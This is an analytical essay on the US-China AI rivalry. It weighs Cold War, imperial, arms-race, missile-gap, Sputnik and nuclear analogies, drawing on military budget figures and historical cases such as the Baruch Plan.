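America's allies have even more to lose from a break with China. By Christensen's figures, China accounted for 21 percent of Japan's trade, 24 percent of South Korea's and 29 percent of Australia's. He quotes the chairman of Hitachi, who said Japan could not exist if it treated China as an enemy. But Christensen made an exception for high technology, which is the part of trade that matters for AI. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, introduced export restrictions similar to America's. America and its allies have thus partly formed a bloc in chipmaking equipment, though Christensen did not expect one for trade as a whole.

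Christensen also found it hard to imagine that China would involve itself directly in Russia's struggle with Ukraine. China has not sent an army, but in 2024 NATO called it a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war because of the parts and materials it supplied. His forecast is still closer to the truth than a prediction of a second Warsaw Pact would have been. On ideology, he said he would change his mind if China tried to destroy democracy in countries that Beijing does not claim as its own. He did not count China's exports of surveillance technology, some of it based on AI, as such an effort, because China sells it to democracies such as France as well as to dictatorships.

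The role of private firms in AI has no real parallel in the Cold War. In the mid-1960s the US government paid for about two thirds of all American research and development, and it owned the bombs and missiles that resulted. Today private investors pay for most American AI. Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, where state money plays a larger part. Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* quotes researchers at OpenAI who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. It adds that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute. If two governments reached an agreement on AI, each would have to make its own companies comply with it.

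The Cold War analogy fits the spread of AI chips better than the spread of AI models. A state that trusts neither power can download a free Chinese or American model and run it on its own territory. Computing power is more concentrated. Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that it is America's most important advantage, and estimates that US firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent. Soviet computers may be a better precedent here than the bomb. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 machines, while the West restricted sales of newer ones, and Soviet computers stayed years behind. China's chipmakers start from a far stronger industrial base, so they may well do better.

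### What the phrase "AI cold war" leaves out

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews how scholars and officials have used the phrase, which they trace to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. They searched two academic databases for "AI cold war", removed works about business or other pairs of countries, and kept 62 publications from before the end of 2024. They also added documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks, choosing the ones they thought most important because there were too many to search systematically.

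Writers who accept the phrase mostly argue from national security. AI has civilian and military uses, it is harder to confine than a missile, and both governments are investing in military versions. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI refers to lasting "decisive superiority on the battlefield", and the Chinese army is preparing for what it calls intelligentized warfare. Beijing officially rejects talk of a new cold war, but the researchers He and Heeks suspect it has helped to popularise the idea by often accusing Washington of a "cold war mentality". A smaller group of writers thinks some of the security fears are genuine but dislikes the conclusions others draw from them.

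The critics say that the phrase exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology companies and defence contractors, and does harm. Among the harms they list are military programmes that each side justifies by pointing to the other's, less cooperation on research and safety, and suspicion of scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. Several critics cite the imaginary "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The complaint about exaggeration has held up least well. It relied on evidence such as a count of 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones, but soon after the review's cut-off date the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American leaders. The critics were still partly right, because the gap in chips remains wide.

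He and Heeks's method is better for surveying arguments than for measuring opinion, because a search for a catchphrase finds people who like it or object to it but misses those who study the same rivalry under another name.

Their own main criticism is that the phrase leaves out every other country. South Korea, a US ally, wants a "sovereign AI" industry that it can also offer to states wary of both powers. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed in 2024 to cooperate on AI with both China and the United States. Its members made different choices about whether to let the Chinese firm Huawei into their mobile networks, depending largely on what their elites thought they would gain or risk. The African Union has an AI strategy that centres on development.

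He and Heeks also cite figures on patents and company values to show that AI ability is less concentrated than the phrase implies. By patents, the European Union is level with China, and all other countries except the United States are together ahead of either. But in the same data the United States is ahead of everyone else combined, which suggests one dominant power more than many competing ones. Third countries have about a tenth of the world's AI computing power between them, so they matter less as builders of leading models than as customers, regulators and suppliers of essential parts, such as Taiwan's chips. Third countries also mattered in the Cold War, when India, Egypt and Yugoslavia refused to join a bloc, so the phrase may oversimplify the Cold War as well.

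### Empires instead of blocs

In October 2026 Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, proposed a different comparison in *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that China and the United States have built a new kind of empire, one that rules over knowledge as well as territory. 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), which gives much of the essay in Chinese, defines an empire as a political body with authority over large territories and populations without their explicit consent. According to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), a summary in Spanish, the essay treats AI as imperial because the two powers behaved like empires before AI and now use it to extend their reach, and because the technology makes others dependent on whoever controls it.

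The argument about dependence is that AI makes the rest of the world rely on a few firms in the United States and China. Ordinary software cost almost nothing to copy, so control of scarce materials mattered little. AI models, however, improve with more computing power, which requires energy, minerals, advanced chips and enormous sums of money. Only those few firms have enough of all these. Everyone else uses models that they cannot inspect, through services that a supplier could reprice or switch off overnight. Poorer countries provide minerals and cheap labour, including workers in Kenya and the Philippines who label training data for a few dollars an hour. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt compare this with nineteenth-century Britain, whose power they attribute less to its colonies than to its control of coaling stations, the Suez Canal, telegraph cables and the sterling system.

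This comparison leads to a different forecast from the Cold War one. The essay argues that empires seldom fall to a rival and more often exhaust themselves. Britain sold imperial assets after 1945 to pay its war debts and build a welfare state. A great power can afford any two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare, but hardly all three. In 2024 the United States already spent more on interest (about $881 billion) than on defence (about $874 billion). China has ample electricity and manufacturing but lacks the best chips, while the United States has the chips but an ageing power grid. The winner may therefore be whichever country can keep paying for the competition, though possibly neither can.

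The economist Andrew Watt calls the essay thought-provoking but finds its treatment of debt confused. He argues that a government that borrows in its own currency faces a problem that careful policy can correct, rather than a crushing burden. The British example supports him, because Britain after 1945 needed dollars, which it could not print, whereas the United States borrows in dollars. Watt also notes that the essay largely leaves out trade imbalances and barely mentions Europe. His criticism does not remove the limits on real resources, since an engineer or a power station used for one purpose cannot be used for another at the same time.

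The essay's definition is also in some tension with its argument. Most countries that use American or Chinese AI have chosen to buy it, which does not in itself make them subjects of an empire. Those that download a model can keep using it whatever its maker decides, though they would still depend on others for chips and for better models later. The Chinese editors who introduced the translation had a different objection, that calling China an "empire" is a product of Western bias.

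The essay is least convincing about speed. It claims that empires, which used to rise and decline over a century or even a millennium, now do so at the pace of machines, but its historical evidence does not show this. The nearest case is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete in 1906, including Britain's own. That gave Germany a chance to catch up, and British naval spending roughly doubled between 1900 and 1914. But Britain was still ahead when war began, and it kept its empire for decades. The empire comparison explains why other countries might become dependent better than it predicts when either power will weaken.

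### Who benefits from the Cold War story?

Schmidt is also central to the complaint that technology firms promote the Cold War story for their own benefit. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned in 2021 that the United States was not prepared to compete with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the commission as full of industry insiders. The commission recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial suppliers. A 2023 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cited by He and Heeks, found that companies and their allies had used the idea of a race to oppose proposed rules on competition, privacy and accountability.

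*The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, updates the charge. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay arguing that obstacles to new data centres and power supplies endangered America's lead over China. If voters accept this argument, a local dispute about a data centre becomes a matter of national security. The article contrasts this with China, where the government cancelled a $37 billion stock offering in 2020 after the founder of Alibaba criticised financial regulators, and then disciplined the whole industry.

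The same article contains much of the evidence that the technology industry did not invent the rivalry. During Trump's first term, Silicon Valley worried about sanctions on Chinese technology companies because it did not want to lose the Chinese market. When the Biden administration restricted chip exports, some American chipmakers lobbied hard against the restrictions. These firms would have gained from less talk of a cold war. Politicians of both parties had also adopted a hard line on China before most technology executives did. The industry's interests still differ, since companies that sell chips want access to China, while those that build models may welcome limits on their Chinese competitors.

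A self-serving argument can also be true. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released a cheap model that beat American ones on some tests, which was evidence of competition that nobody could dismiss as lobbying. But real competition from China does not show that regulation would cause the United States to lose. China caught up in models under a government that regulated its technology companies severely, which counts against that claim. A defender of the firms could answer that the crackdown destroyed about $2 trillion in company value and that China might otherwise have done better still. Settling the matter would require estimating how much a particular rule would delay American companies and comparing that delay with their lead. The answer would be very different for a two-week safety test than for a ban on new data centres, and the Cold War comparison does not help distinguish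 between them.

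## Is the competition over AI an arms race?

As political scientists define the term, the competition over AI was not an arms race in 2021 and probably is not one now, though the Pentagon has asked for enough money to change that. Companies that oppose new rules for AI often say that the United States is in an arms race with China, but they use the term more broadly.

### The definition, applied to AI

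An *arms race* is a rapid, competitive military build-up in which each rival responds to the other. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a stricter definition from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace. The rivals must have roughly comparable capabilities, and the foreign and defence policies of each must depend heavily on the other's. Their military spending must also grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of the rivalry and not domestic politics. Wallace treated growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as normal, and expected more than 10 percent in an arms race, sometimes 20 to 25.

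Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions for an arms race on capabilities and policies, but did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Private companies were investing far more, but mostly not in weapons.

This argument is incomplete, because spending that makes up a small share of a budget can still be growing very fast. The threshold is also strict. British naval spending doubled between 1900 and 1914, which is growth of only about 5 percent a year. Wallace would call that normal, yet Scharre cites the Anglo-German naval race as a classic example of an arms race. Spending rose faster in some of those years, so whether it meets the threshold depends on the years chosen. Scharre acknowledges that other scholars use different thresholds, or none.

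### Military spending in 2026

The American figures are much higher now, at least in budget requests. In April 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) requested $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure and $2.9 billion for other AI projects in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Together these come to 3.4 percent of the department's total request, about five times the share that Scharre cited. The department also requested $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, though many drones use little AI. DAWG, the Pentagon's group for autonomous weapons, had received $225.9 million the year before. The new request for the group was $54.6 billion, an increase of 24,070 percent according to Breaking Defense (2026).

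Nearly all of this money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking about $50 billion that way, to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill offers $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG (*Defense, 2027*). In late November Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said that Congress was out of time for reconciliation and that he expected a total defence budget closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

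If Coons is right, American military spending will hardly grow. The Congressional Research Service puts the 2026 budget at $1.01 trillion and the 2027 request at 44 percent more, an increase that would easily have passed Wallace's test. China's official defence budget rose by 7 percent in 2026, a slightly smaller rise than the year before, according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). China spends more than it reports, and CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* cites outside estimates of $335 billion to $341 billion for 2025, against an official figure of about $247 billion. But hidden spending raises the growth rate only if it grows faster than the official budget. On these numbers, if Coons is right, neither country's spending will grow by 10 percent.

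The rivalry with China also did not cause all of the American funding requests. The United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, and in June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, including $21 billion to replace munitions. The request contained no dedicated money for the AI software that Trump had ordered the government to adopt that same month, as Lackey (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. Lackey's company sells such software, so Lackey has a stake in the matter, but a government in a desperate race would probably have funded its own orders.

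Wallace's measure could still miss a buildup of autonomous weapons, because they could multiply while total spending stood still. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that without the extra money the department might buy fewer traditional weapons to afford drones. Even the Senate's $3 billion is 13 times DAWG's budget for 2026.

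China's military also wants AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that China's military published in 2023 and 2024, looking at command, intelligence and targeting. The requests show what officers want, but not how much they spend. Scharre has kept his view. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he said AI made up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the winner is the military whose culture lets it use the technology well.

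### Weapons, products and finishing lines

An "AI race" may mean a competition to build weapons, sell products, or reach some decisive point first. People often take evidence of one as evidence of another. A good new Chinese chatbot, for example, shows that Chinese companies are competitive, but it is weak evidence of how good China's missiles are.

In earlier arms races, governments could count battleships or warheads. James Lewis, of the think tank CEPA, points out that AI has so many statistics, and so little agreement on which matter, that a careful selection can support any story. He thinks the competition is mostly commercial, so the best measures are revenue and market share. In a commercial race, the company in second place can still do well.

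But military and commercial AI have become harder to separate. Chatham House notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each signed deals with the US Department of Defense by 2025, and that the department launched its own generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December of that year. When a company improves a model for its business customers, it can now improve the army's software too. This weakens Lewis's argument that the leading companies are not building weapons.

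The idea that the AI race has a finish line comes from the space race, which the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan invokes. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply that the race to the Moon had an obvious end, but the competition over AI has none. One country gets ahead, the other catches up, and the competition continues. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. They think politicians who promise victory should say whether they mean this.

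They also argue that when a leader speeds up, its rivals often do too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

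Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that make advanced chips, where an advantage depends on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. Their argument therefore applies better to AI models than to chips. The race could still have a finishing line if an intelligence explosion turned a short lead into a permanent one. They doubt this because they expect hardware and electricity to limit progress.

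### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a race before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later the Gaither Committee, a group of experts President Dwight Eisenhower had asked to study civil defence, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It recommended $44 billion of extra spending over five years, in total more than one year's defence budget.

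American intelligence agencies had no reliable count of Soviet missiles, so they estimated how many the Soviet Union could build. Journalists and politicians often treated these estimates as predictions, and some gave higher figures of their own. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

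| Source and date | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| US intelligence, August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist, August 1958 | 500 in 1960 and 1,000 in 1961 |
| US intelligence, June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| US intelligence, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later counts of the actual force in 1961 | Four to six launchers |

U-2 spy planes had flown over parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding the missiles, but the missiles might have been somewhere else. Then in August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. No country had protested when Sputnik passed overhead, which made it easier for America to fly satellites over other countries. Over the next year, further satellites photographed most of the places where the missiles could have been,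 and the estimates fell sharply.

In 1961 there was a missile gap in America's favour. That October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, announced that the United States had dozens of ICBMs, 96 missiles on submarines and about 600 heavy bombers.

In 1962 the Soviet leaders, whose weakness was now public, tried to make up for it by sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba. They then built about 1,600 ICBMs by the mid-1970s. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines by 1967. Robert McNamara, who was defense secretary for most of the American build-up, said that year that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal.

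The false belief in a missile gap does not fully explain the nuclear arms race, because Kennedy went on expanding the missile force after he knew that the gap did not exist. Congress and the air force wanted more missiles, and he had promised strength. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin mentions a study, based on documents that are still classified, that largely ruled out arms racing as an explanation for what either side built. The missile gap is therefore better evidence that governments can badly misjudge a race than that such mistakes cause one.

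AI may be harder to assess than missiles, because satellite photographs of a data centre do not show how good the models inside it are.

### Sputnik and DeepSeek

American politicians called the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 a "Sputnik moment", meaning that a rival had shown an ability Americans thought it lacked. Sputnik and R1 both came as a shock. On January 27, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would reduce demand for its chips.

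Liu and Widder compared what American and Chinese officials and internet users wrote about DeepSeek in the following months. DeepSeek had used chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. A US congressional committee took this as a reason for tighter controls, while Xinhua took it as proof that controls did not work. Engineers on the Chinese website Zhihu were pleased with the model but noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software. People used the same event to argue for opposite policies, much as they had used Sputnik to argue for both a space programme and a missile programme.

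DeepSeek had much smaller consequences than Sputnik. Within a year of Sputnik, the United States had founded NASA and the military research agency ARPA, and Congress had passed a law to fund science and foreign-language teaching. DeepSeek led to no comparable agency. The best-known American investment of January 2025 was Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan, which its backers announced on January 21, before the panic over DeepSeek began. Nvidia's shares recovered within months.

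Rivals could also learn more from DeepSeek than from Sputnik. Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not how to build one. DeepSeek published its model and described its methods, so American companies could study both immediately. In both cases people inferred too much from one success, taking a single satellite as a sign of hundreds of missiles and one efficient model as a sign that computing power had stopped mattering. Exaggerated alarm can still have good results, as the money for science teaching after Sputnik probably did.

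### Do arms races cause wars?

The standard example of an arms race is the naval race between Britain and Germany before they went to war in 1914. Germany began to build a large battle fleet under laws of 1898 and 1900, and Britain built more ships to stay ahead. In 1909 British ministers wrongly feared that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced, and Britain ordered eight battleships that year instead of four.

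The naval race had damaged relations between Britain and Germany and helped push Britain closer to France and Russia. But by 1912 Germany was turning its attention back to its army, and Britain entered the war because of Belgium and the danger to France, not the naval race. The build-up on land may have mattered more. Russia was due to complete a major expansion of its army in 1917, and some German generals preferred to fight before then. If so, the danger came from the belief that Germany's chances would get worse if it waited. Arbel and Tokson similarly fear that, with AI, a state might attack because it thinks its rival is about to acquire a weapon it could not defend against.

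Gavin's counterexample is the naval competition between Britain and France in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 France launched the *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad warship. Britain answered a year later with the larger HMS *Warrior*, and built coastal forts because it feared a French invasion. The two countries never came close to war. They had recently fought as allies against Russia in the Crimea, and in 1860 they signed a treaty to cut tariffs. An arms race seems much less dangerous between states with few serious quarrels than between states with many.

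Scholars have also tried to measure how often arms races lead to war. In the 1979 article from which Scharre took his definition, Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between states from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only three of the other 71. Critics objected that Wallace had counted each pair of enemies in the world wars separately, so that two wars supplied many of his cases. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined such cases and measured arms races differently. He found that only three of 12 disputes with a mutual build-up led to war, and that 10 of 13 wars had started without one. Susan Sample later found a link between arms races and war before 1945 but no clear link afterwards, possibly because nuclear weapons had made leaders more careful.

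Even a strong correlation between arms races and war would not show that the races cause war, because states that expect a war have good reason to arm for it. Gavin reports that scholars have reached no consensus, but that many see arms races mainly as a response to political conflict. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that building weapons is sometimes the right choice even if a rival will respond, and that at other times restraint or arms control is better. The historical record gives little support to the claim that an AI arms race would by itself lead to war. It gives more reason to worry about a race that coincides with a territorial dispute, such as the one between the United States and China over Taiwan.

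### Does calling it a race make it one?

Like Liu and Widder, Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race may create one, but they put more weight on how the rival responds. A government that believes it is in a race invests more and relaxes its rules. Its rival cannot be sure that these steps are defensive, so it does the same. This is a version of the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe.

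There is good evidence for the first step. Hegseth has ordered the military to adopt AI quickly, arguing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what people want. Industry lobbyists cited the race when they asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. It is less clear that China responds to American talk. Its military budget grew slightly more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, though the budget would not show a change in priorities or in what Chinese companies do.

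Scharre mainly worries that a perceived race will lead armed forces to use AI systems before testing them properly. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the V-22's managers were hurrying to meet a funding deadline, not to beat a rival. Armed forces evidently take such shortcuts even without an arms race, and a belief that China is about to get ahead would give them another reason to do so.

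The usual reply is that rivals compete whatever anyone calls it. China announced in July 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, before most of the American talk about a race. Lewis dislikes the phrase "arms race" as much as Arbel and Tokson do, but he accepts that China wants to overtake the United States and that Washington has to respond. Companies would also keep competing for customers if both governments stopped talking about a race. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) describes trends that could draw in more countries, including a boom in defence technology and many governments' wish to have their own AI.

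Restraint by one side does not always calm the other. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended America's programme to develop biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built the largest such programme in history. Soviet officials had many motives, including a suspicion that the Americans were cheating too, but they were not responding to American boasts about winning a race.

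Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead in AI is worth having, and recommend that the United States invest in chips, data centres and electricity to keep it. They object to treating the lead as so valuable that nobody needs to weigh it against the harm an accident could do. People who think the race is real could agree, unless they also believe that it has a finishing line and that the line is close.

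## What does the history of nuclear weapons teach about AI?

Nuclear weapons have become the favourite precedent for AI in government and the press, as Gibbons observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the US pursue advanced AI through something like the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The bomb is good evidence that a technology can arrive quickly and change how states deal with each other, but much weaker evidence that the first state to have such a technology can impose its will on the rest.

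### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that combined "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then checked reference lists for more. Each work had to focus on AI's risks or governance, engage with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations.

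Works comparing AI with nuclear weapons cover four topics. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists knew that a bomb might be possible but nobody had worked out how to control it. Others borrow from nuclear strategy, especially deterrence theory. Many look for models among international institutions and treaties, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The newest works concern domestic safety rules. One proposal would make AI developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, as nuclear regulators require.

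Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to be useful. Hatz replies that much of the literature does not depend on the two being very similar. Nuclear history can supply warnings about policies that failed and concepts, such as deterrence and arms control, that help people describe a rivalry precisely. It can also lend credibility to bold proposals. Governments seriously discussed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body in 1946, so a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss as fantasy.

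Hatz is right about concepts and bold options, which can be useful even if the technologies have little in common. Warnings depend more on how similar the technologies are. If a plan failed in 1946 for a reason that no longer exists, its failure is weak evidence about AI, so anyone who repeats the warning must show that the cause exists today. The review also left out works that made no recommendations, which may have excluded some sceptics. It is a better guide to how people use the comparison than to whether their lessons are correct.

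### From fission to mutual vulnerability

The early dates are the strongest historical argument for expecting rapid change.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Chemists in Berlin find evidence that uranium atoms can split (fission) | – |
| August 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Project | Under 4 years |
| July–August 1945 | The United States tests a bomb, then destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 3 years |
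| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb | 4 years |
| Mid-1960s | Each superpower can destroy the other even after a surprise attack | About 15 years |

The last of these is *mutual assured destruction*. Its date is approximate, since Kennedy was already unwilling to risk losing a few cities in 1962. But it clearly took much longer to develop than the bomb, because both sides first had to build large arsenals, long-range missiles and submarines to carry some of the missiles.

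The bomb also transformed the rules of the strategic order but did little to change the ranking of states. The great powers became far more cautious about fighting each other directly. But the United States and the Soviet Union were already the strongest states in 1945 because of their armies and industries. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, and both went on losing their empires. So even one of the fastest and most dramatic inventions did not quickly turn weak states into strong ones.

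Money explains only part of the Manhattan Project's speed. At its peak, the project cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP in a year. Private AI investment in the United States reached nearly the same share in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But the Manhattan Project had one customer and one goal during a war, whereas AI companies have many customers and goals. Spending a similar share of GDP on AI therefore need not produce a comparable breakthrough as quickly.

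Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, which continued after that fear had lost its basis. In 1942 Germany gave up trying to build a weapon quickly, and by the end of 1944 American investigators had good evidence that it had none. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, but almost all his colleagues stayed. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had first urged Washington to study the bomb, and about 70 other scientists petitioned President Harry Truman to restrict its use. Three weeks later the United States bombed Hiroshima. A government that starts a crash programme in AI because of a rival's supposed progress may likewise find it hard to stop after learning that the rival is far behind.

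### Four years alone with the bomb

American officials disagreed widely about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In 1944 the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought other countries might catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as many as twenty, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

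Spies sped up the Soviet work on nuclear weapons. In one of the studies Hatz covers, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from their success that even very tight security would not give a leading AI project much time to spare. He expects the main ideas to leak and rival teams to stay close behind, so he rejects plans that leave most safety research until just before very powerful AI arrives.

While the United States was the only country with the bomb, it won few concessions from Moscow by threats. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. At their meeting in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next few years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and communists seized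 power in Czechoslovakia. In 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, although these planes could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift kept the city supplied until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

The results were poor partly because the arsenal was tiny. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. It kept none of them assembled, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the attack alone would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

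The Soviet army gave Stalin a way to hit back without a bomb of his own. The threat of atomic attack was also too large for most disputes. Moscow had little reason to believe that Truman would destroy Soviet cities over the government of Czechoslovakia, and Truman regarded the bomb as a last resort. Stalin hurried to get a bomb, though he said publicly that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves.

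The American nuclear monopoly may still have helped a good deal with defence. It may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe or on the planes supplying Berlin, and it probably made American leaders more willing to promise to defend their allies. Nobody can show that Stalin would otherwise have attacked, but using a weapon to prevent an invasion is easier than using it to make a rival give up something it already holds.

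A state that came first in AI would face similar obstacles. It would need enough chips to run its system widely, armed forces that could use it, and a threat its rival believed. The rival would still have nuclear weapons. But the leading state might be in a better position than Truman was. Copying software takes far less time than building bombs, and a government might be much more willing to disable a rival's networks than to destroy its cities. An AI system might also help build its own successor, which an atomic bomb could not do. The years from 1945 to 1949 are therefore good evidence against the idea that any lead brings dominance, but they do not rule out dominance by a state whose lead keeps growing.

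The United States also tried to negotiate from its lead, as some American policymakers now hope to do with China.

### The failure of the Baruch Plan

The physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill during the war to discuss the bomb with the Soviet Union before anyone used it, but they refused. In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson, of the State Department, and David Lilienthal, a public administrator, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. This would prevent states from building bombs in secret under cover of peaceful research. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to present the American position, took a revised version to the United Nations in June.

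Baruch added that violators should be certain to face punishment, and that no country should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union replied five days later that all countries should ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones first, and discuss controls afterwards. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since Moscow could veto the plan in the Security Council, its abstention effectively ended the plan's chances.

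The two sides disagreed over sequence because Baruch's proposal required the Soviet Union to accept inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. If the arrangement had collapsed, only the United States would have had the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarizes, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb. Mahmood similarly observes that arms agreements tend to follow parity.

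A plausible lesson for AI is that a rival is unlikely to accept limits that lock in its inferiority, which counts against the plan to negotiate from a two-year lead. But the case cannot prove this. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and was deeply hostile to foreign inspectors, so he might have rejected a fairer plan too. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, blame several things, including growing Cold War tension, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, and they warn that this is a single case.

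They also find it encouraging that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the bomb led powerful people to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive. An AI disaster might have a similar effect, but the opportunity might be short, so governments would do well to have a plan ready. Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it took more than a decade to create the first international nuclear authority. The IAEA opened in 1957 with a more modest task than the one Acheson and Lilienthal had proposed. If AI can change the strategic order within a few years, institutions that take a decade to create will arrive too late.

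### From mutual assured destruction to mutual assured AI malfunction

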